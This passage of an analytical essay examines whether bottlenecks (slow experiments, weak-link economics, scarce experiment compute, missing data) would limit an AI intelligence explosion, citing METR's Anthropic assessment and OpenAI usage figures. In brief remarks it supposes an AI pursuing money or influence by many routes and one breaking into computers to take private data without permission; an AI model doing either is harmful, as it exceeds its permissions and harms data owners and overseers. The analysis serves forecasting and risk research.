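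A crowd of copies can sometimes avoid the wait by preparing for every possible result in advance, but this soon gets expensive. Suppose an engineer improves a machine in ten rounds of one month each. In each round, the engineer tests ten options, and the best one determines which options make sense next. Testing combinations of options takes fewer rounds but many more tests:

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time |
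|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 months |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5 months |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 months |
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 month |

Halving the time takes five times as many tests, which could be worthwhile when time is short. Finishing in one month takes 100 million times as many. Trammell makes the same point about AI research. If each of a model's 10 trillion weights were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test.

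The limit on useful copies can rise, however. Trammell calls tools that let more researchers work at once "parallelization technology". One example is a factory simulator accurate enough to test many changes side by side. He expects a large one-time jump when AI systems replace human researchers, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. He also thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. Hardly anyone has measured this limit for AI agents. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

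Dependent steps also limit how fast an AI could improve itself. In 1985, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an explosive case in which AI does the research behind faster computers, so each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen if each round of improvement has a minimum length. He calls the length of a round its "generation time", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, computers have doubled in speed five times and are 32 times as fast, rather than infinitely fast. But from then on they get 16 times faster every year, which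 is still far too fast for people to follow.

### When better thinking removes slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same and only their speed changes. This is often wrong in research, because much of the slow work is testing ideas that fail, and someone who picks better ideas has fewer of those tests to run.

Suppose a company looks for a drug by testing one candidate at a time. Each attempt takes a year of thinking and a two-year trial, and 10% of trials succeed. If the attempts are independent, the company needs 1/0.1 = 10 of them on average, which takes 30 years. An AI that does the thinking 100 times faster cuts each attempt to 2.01 years and the search to about 20 years. This makes the search about 1.5 times faster, and by Amdahl's law, 1.5 is the limit however fast the thinking becomes.

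Suppose the AI also chooses candidates well enough to raise the success rate to 30%. The company then needs 3.3 trials on average, and the search takes 6.7 years. The overall speed-up is 4.5, three times the supposed ceiling, even though each trial takes as long as before. Even with perfect selection, the company would still have to run one trial, so the search could never take less than two years.

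The saving in time is smaller if the company can afford to run trials side by side. Ten simultaneous trials take two years whatever their success rate. Better selection then raises the chance of at least one success from 65% to 97%, or lets the company run fewer trials. How much an AI could improve the success rate depends on how well it can predict trial results.

An AI might also find a different route to the same goal. For centuries, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. The telegraph cable of 1866 cut the time from more than a week to minutes, so a forecast of message speed based on the limits of steamships would have been badly wrong. But the new route also had slow steps, since it took nine years and several failed attempts to lay a cable that lasted.

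A bottleneck in one plan shows only that this plan is slow. To show that an AI couldn't reach the goal within a given time, someone would have to argue that every route to it includes a slow step. This is plausible when the goal is to prove that a treatment keeps people healthy for ten years, because somebody has to wait ten years. It's much less plausible for a broad goal such as making money or gaining influence, which an AI could pursue in many ways.

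Sometimes an AI can choose a different problem. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October, but its successes were remarkable. An AI judged only by the problems it solves can do very well by avoiding the slow ones.

Finally, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people with faster tools often attempt something more ambitious instead of finishing early. In the ten-year project, an AI that took the full ten years could do the equivalent of 400 years of thinking in addition to the same six years of slow steps. The result might be a much better telescope or drug, an improvement that the formula for speed doesn't measure.

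### How much of the lead is left

Bottlenecks slow people down too, so the AI keeps a lead, though a much smaller one than "100 times faster" suggests. In the ten-year project, the people take ten years and the AI takes 6.04, so the AI finishes almost four years earlier.

If people use AI to speed up their thinking tenfold, they finish in 6.4 years. The rival AI thinks ten times as fast as they do but finishes only about four months earlier. When both sides think quickly, the lead depends mostly on who needs fewer slow steps. An AI that needs three trials where people need ten would again be years ahead.

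The slow steps may also take longer for one side than the other. An AI without a laboratory would have to hire or gain access to one, while people who already have one might wait months for a committee to approve an experiment.

### Weak links

Fast thinking can often replace some of the slow part of a problem, as when a simulation makes one of several experiments unnecessary. Amdahl's law does not account for this substitution. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to laboratory work, and researchers respond by using 5% more thinking for every hour in the laboratory, the elasticity is about 0.5.

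An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is below 1, an unlimited supply of one input still leaves output limited by the other. At 1 or above, unlimited thinking alone would in principle produce unlimited output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks with an elasticity below 1, which makes every task a potential "weak link". Leaving out the weights for how important each task is, their equation is

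Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ are the outputs of the *n* tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Two tasks with an output of 2 each then give a total of 1. If an AI multiplies the output of one task by 1,000, the total rises to 1.998. It can never exceed 2, however good the AI gets at that task.

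Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If a share *q* of all spending went on those tasks beforehand, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − *q*), which has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that cognitive work, anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making this work infinitely productive would raise output by slightly less than a fifth. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure, and there is little reason to think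 it is the same for every kind of work.

History gives some support to the idea that the slowest step limits overall progress. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over new tasks. The figure is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. The estimate falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

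Weak links also help explain Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. The usual example is a string quartet, which needs the same four musicians for the same half hour as it did in 1800, while a factory needs far fewer workers to make a shirt than it did then. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with shirts. People spend a growing share of their money on whatever machines can't speed up, which slows the growth of the whole economy.

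Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and make growth explode, but sectors that are hard to improve would hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti give an example in which people must always do 5% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at their 5%.

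### Weak links in research

Arguments that an AI would outpace humanity are usually about solving problems rather than producing goods. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore applies the weak-link equation to research. His central examples use an elasticity of 0.5, close to the median from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared the people in research teams, not machines, so it's only indirect evidence about AI. Economists disagree about the figure for AI research itself.

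About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Benjamin Jones finds that research would progress 2.25 times as fast if all of these became infinitely productive. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 times, but researchers could also spend the money they saved on the remaining tasks, increasing the funding for those tasks by half. More funding can speed up some tasks, for instance by paying for more technicians, but it can't shorten a four-year trial to two years. If AI can improve only half of that third, because the rest goes on things like microscopes, electricity and buildings, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

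Taking over more of the researchers' own tasks makes a much larger difference. If an infinitely capable AI took over 25% of them, and machines became just as capable at the tasks they already do, research could go at most four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the AI to take over slightly more than half, and taking over 90% would allow a speed-up of at most 225 times. So an AI that is good at nearly all research tasks could speed up research more than one that is brilliant at a few.

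Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy as a whole. An AI could therefore outpace people in one field but not in all fields at once. For example, it could speed up pure mathematics enormously but have much less effect on particle physics or medicine.

### Whether fast automation removes the links

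The ceilings above hold only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, and AI keeps taking over new ones. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek make this case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), finding that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a "singularity", meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. As Ord points out, probably nobody in the field takes the infinity literally. It stands for growth that stays extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

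Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same possibility, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both sides agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about how soon machines will take over the last tasks and whether some of those tasks will always need people.

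Past growth can't show whether machines will eventually take over every task. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether they do or 3% of tasks remain out of reach for good. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even the faster scenario is too slow, and expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% a year by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

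AI research gives the objection some support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. A share of work at one company isn't the same as the share of tasks in an economist's model, and AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. But if the share can rise that much in five months, a ceiling based on today's share could soon be out of date.

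*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. In this model, the slower of the two sets the pace of AI progress, so taking over more tasks isn't enough if the AI does them inefficiently. The paper also criticises simpler models in which numbers can always make up for ability. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to count a million copies of a mediocre researcher as a brilliant one.

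The objection seems strongest for entirely digital work, where an AI can take over a new task as soon as it is good enough. It is weaker where the remaining step is a wait. A laboratory can replace its technician with a robot, but its cells will still take as long to grow. Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they would slow progress. They list processes that take a long time as a separate obstacle, with training runs of three months or more as the main example. Developers can partly avoid this wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far this can go.

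## Checking the compute

AI research needs computing power for more than long training runs. Some chips run the AI researchers themselves, which read, reason and write code. Others supply experiment compute, which is used to test new ideas, often by training a small model with a proposed change and measuring whether it performs better. An AI with plenty of compute for thinking could still have far too little for experiments.

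### What it costs to run the copies

Outside AI research, an AI mostly needs compute for thinking, and the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem give a rough idea of the price. Each produced about 41 tokens a second, or 3.5 million a day. At $50 per million tokens, that costs about $177 a day per agent. Running 30,000 such agents for a year, to match the number of experts in the DeepMind bar, would cost about $1.9 billion, and running a million would cost $65 billion.

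In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. So a leading AI company could afford as many copies as a research field has experts, but a million copies would cost more than its whole compute budget. The company would pay less than these public prices, which include the seller's profit.

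AI research is different because a large workforce also needs chips for its experiments. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Suppose 2,000 researchers share 200,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If two million AI researchers shared the same chips, there would be one chip for every ten researchers.

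People disagree about how much this would matter. The dispute is mostly about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone make AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### Whether the workforce can grow fast enough

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas tend to come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

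AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities can. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. But part of that growth comes from buying more and cheaper computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, effective compute would grow only through better algorithms, about threefold a year, and an 18-fold increase would take about two years and eight months.

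Even the 3-fold figure may depend on growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, or about 2.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI, a research group, warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the gain came from a few changes that help more as models get larger. If that's right, progress in algorithms would slow once companies stopped adding chips.

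Chan and colleagues examine whether growth in the AI workforce could outrun these diminishing returns, using a measure called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1, because each improvement then enlarges the workforce by more than enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the work and the returns stayed that high, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This calculation assumes that nothing else holds the research back, but a shortage of compute for experiments could.

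### A formula with a ceiling

The usual way to represent such a shortage is with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is the amount of thinking, all relative to today. The weight *a* reflects how important compute is, and *r* reflects how easily thinking can replace it. This is another weak-link formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − *r*), so *r* = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5.

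If *r* is negative and compute stays at 1 while thinking grows without limit, *L*^*r* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/*r*). With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.5, for example, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or four times today's pace. The table gives the pace for other values, again with *a* = 0.5.

| Thinking compared with today | r = −1 | r = −0.5 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
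| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | No ceiling |

The gap between the columns is fairly small with ten times as much thinking but very large with a million times as much. So a small error in *r* hardly affects a forecast for the next year or two, but it can change whether a longer forecast includes an explosion at all.

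In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson discusses the formula and reports that economists' estimates of *r* for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a value of about −0.4, from US manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion could end early. At −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. The pace would then fall below the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effective research effort could no longer grow.

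### Two estimates with opposite answers

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. Chip prices and wages change over time, and companies respond by changing how much compute they buy per employee. A large response suggests that compute and people can easily replace each other:

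K/H = c × (w/p)^σ

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is their wage, *p* is the price of compute, *c* is a constant and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 41% when σ is 0.5 and quadruples when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. At that value, thinking can replace compute so easily that there is no ceiling.

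They then considered that a company with larger models may need larger experiments, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in one a thousand times the size. So they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its leading models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

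The estimates conflict because compute got cheaper while experiments at the largest scale got more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, one experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. We would expect this if chips could replace people and companies bought more compute because it was cheaper. We would also expect it if companies couldn't do without large experiments and had to spend more on them as they got more expensive.

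More data of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the matter. Even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the estimate for compute stays above 1 and the estimate for experiments stays below 1. Choosing between them depends on whether small experiments are good enough for AI research.

Both estimates also rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The data for the first estimate are better. But if the first model were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the elasticity, and doing so changed it completely.

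Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, people could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Davidson thinks the ceiling is probably much higher than economists' estimates imply. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion might multiply the amount of thinking by a million, an extrapolation he calls "truly heroic". The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, rather than the median. Their median guess was six times.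 Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the effect is plausible because, as with the drug trials earlier, someone who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

Davidson also argues that the supply of experiments would grow during a software explosion even if the supply of chips didn't, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The argument holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that become small compared with the leading models.

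Researchers may also have several ways to improve an AI, and they need only one that isn't limited by compute. They could write better software around an existing model, generate better training data or stop failing experiments early. Economists often find that companies can replace one input with another more easily over longer periods, because they have time to reorganise their work. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

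Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings look too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold on today's chips, so he rules out any *r* below about −0.3. His best guess is between −0.2 and 0. The argument rests on informed intuition, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

A related objection, from the online forum LessWrong, is that the formula gives absurd results at historical extremes. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set off the deep learning boom by training AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming graphics cards. A leading AI company now has well over a million times as much computing power. The formula implies that with a millionth of today's compute and an *r* of −0.2, even an unlimited number of geniuses would need about 31,000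 years to make one year's progress at today's pace. Ideas were easier to find in 2012, but surely not by enough to explain how three people did so much with even less compute.

Counting experiments instead of compute avoids this result, because the leading models of 2012 were so small that two graphics cards were enough to work at the frontier. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years. If progress depended strictly on that number, it would have slowed, but it didn't. The number of researchers grew a lot over the same period and may have made up for part of the loss, so the elasticity could still be below 1, though it is hard to see how it could be zero.

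Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion and perhaps a great deal later, but it may matter more early on than he expects. At an *r* of −0.2, a thousandfold increase in thinking makes progress 10 times faster, which would still be extraordinary but is less than the 32 times at an *r* of 0.

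### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They add up the ways in which better algorithms help researchers find further improvements. The condition is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. To keep improving them at the same percentage rate, researchers must add 1% more efficiency each month than before. If the direct effect is 0.4, they add only 0.4% more, because ideas have become harder to find, and better AI has to supply the other 0.6%.

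Suppose algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI 0.5% more able, and AI that is 1% more able raises research output by 0.8%. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to a total of 0.8, so progress slows down. If AI becomes useful enough that the gain in research output rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. A shortage of experiment compute or human judgement would lower the total again.

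Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15% per point and 2.4-fold at 9%. They stress that the data are poor, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

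On these figures, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. How fast the loop is strengthening may matter more than the difference between these estimates. If its strength doubled every year, it would close a 1.7-fold gap in about nine months and a tenfold gap in a little over three years. If compute became scarcer as AI improved, the loop might not close either gap.

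In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the acceleration would last even if it began. He argues that the hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding, bottlenecks and physical limits on hardware. He also argues that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For instance, computers have become exponentially more powerful, while chess programs and weather forecasts have improved only steadily.

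Thorstad makes a strong case against endless growth, but a weaker one against a burst of growth that lasts a year or two and then fades. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a burst quite possible, since the strength of the loop can change. Steady improvement can also add up to a lot. Stockfish usually gains 50 rating points a year, or 400 in eight years, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

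### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much the loop has already sped up AI development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

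Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures that METR could publish. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extended to messier work.

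METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be one such factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by these models, in three of the four measures it examined. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

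*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against a low ceiling, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

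### How much of the speed-up came from chips

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from METR's result how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become. AI ability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute isn't growing faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes two to three times as fast.

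Cotra then assumes that thinking and experiment compute matter about equally, as in the *r* = 0 column above. Under that assumption, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, so researchers need to get 4 to 9 times as much done. She raises her guess to about 10 because the faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

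The calculation is very sensitive to *r*. With experiment compute held fixed, tripling the pace of software progress takes 9 times as much thinking if *r* is 0, 12 times if it is −0.2 and 42 times if it is −0.5, while no amount is enough if it is −1. If thinking alone had tripled the pace of software progress at Anthropic, the lowest ceiling in the table would be wrong.

But Anthropic probably didn't hold experiment compute fixed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a model that weights thinking at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45. If both triple, software progress also triples, so the researchers need to become only three times as productive, not nine.

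This also changes how much of the gain is due to AI. If 55% of METR's 80% comes from better thinking and the rest from extra chips, AI's share is 44%. Tadepalli concludes that it is below half. His argument holds only if Anthropic could expand its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI's share is larger. Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, by You's estimate, which makes a large expansion plausible, though the total includes training and serving customers.

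METR's confidence about training compute doesn't address Tadepalli's argument, because experiments are a separate use of chips. To find out who is right, outsiders would need to know how much compute went to experiments and how much to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this split. Anthropic has started to publish measurements of how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But it dropped a planned METR check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

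### What OpenAI's researchers do with their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) focuses less on the pace of progress and more on daily work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000.

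These figures measure effort rather than results. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or on something nobody needed. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Code output has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Using this figure and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. But he also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be,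 which seems doubtful now that a machine can write thousands of lines in minutes.

The number of experiments per researcher is more relevant to the compute debate. At OpenAI it rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. If the number of experiments doubles while compute doubles, the agents may not have made research use compute any more efficiently. The experiments could also have become smaller, or researchers might be testing weaker ideas because testing is now so easy. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

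An episode in August suggests that this compute was scarce. OpenAI had found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted work on the model to more secure computers. In the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if compute was limiting what they could try.

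This doesn't contradict METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic. A company can be short of compute every day and still speed up if it keeps adding chips. In a software intelligence explosion, it would stop getting new chips, and neither company has yet tried to do research under those conditions.

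## Checking the data

Even an AI with plenty of chips may lack a fact it needs. A thousand copies could read a year's scientific papers in under an hour, but they would learn only what scientists had published. Much useful knowledge was never recorded anywhere, and some of what was recorded is wrong.

### Four gaps in the world's data

Some knowledge has never been written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new Canadian laser. He found nobody who had built a working one from published articles alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had one. They needed tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but can't fully put into words. As Hayek pointed out, knowledge of local conditions often goes unrecorded too. For example, a nurse may know which monitor on the ward gives false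 alarms but never have had a reason to write it down.

Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this gap is easy to underestimate, because text about a task isn't a record of someone doing it. The internet is full of advice on negotiation but contains few negotiations recorded step by step. Training an AI on the advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. To judge how much this matters, Reed asks how good AI would now be at coding if the internet had never existed. Reed thinks AI is in that position for most kinds of work today.

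Companies keep other data private, including designs, customer records and failed experiments, because competitors could use them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI companies could pay enough to persuade them to sell, but gives an example of how the deal might fail. Three companies make bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry's profits rise to $5, but the third company has the scarce data and takes $4 of that. Each company would therefore rather be the one that holds out, so perhaps nobody sells.

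Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is. It expects many companies to agree to exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on a company's data works only for that company. These deals would produce many separate AIs, each trained on one company's data, rather than one AI trained on all of it. An AI that was good at breaking into computers might get the data without permission, so privacy is a weaker limit in arguments about catastrophe than in economic forecasts.

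Published findings can also be wrong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The usual test of success is a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 55% of the findings and 49% of the papers passed it. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 29% to 75%. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second study may have differed in some way that mattered. Earlier projects found similar problems in laboratory research on cancer.

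Errors like these add up when an AI combines findings, as Swanson did with fish oil. If a conclusion depends on three findings, each with an even chance of being right, all three are right only one time in eight. The replication project also tested how well people and machines could predict which findings would hold up, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Science* magazine reported in *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn’t replicate* (2026) that there is no reliable way to tell in advance. A more capable AI might do better, because weak studies often leave clues such as small samples, but studies that failed and were never published leave none.

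The last gap remains even when every record is accurate. Suppose a health survey of 2,000 people asks whether they take a certain supplement.

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Take the supplement | 700 | 300 |
| Don't take it | 300 | 700 |

Two explanations fit the survey exactly. One is that the supplement works and raises a person's chance of being healthy from 30% to 70%. The other is that it does nothing, but people who exercise are more likely to take it. If 90% of people who exercise are healthy but only 10% of people who don't, and 750 of the takers exercise but only 250 of the non-takers, then 0.9 × 750 + 0.1 × 250 = 700 takers are healthy and 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 750 = 300 non-takers are healthy.

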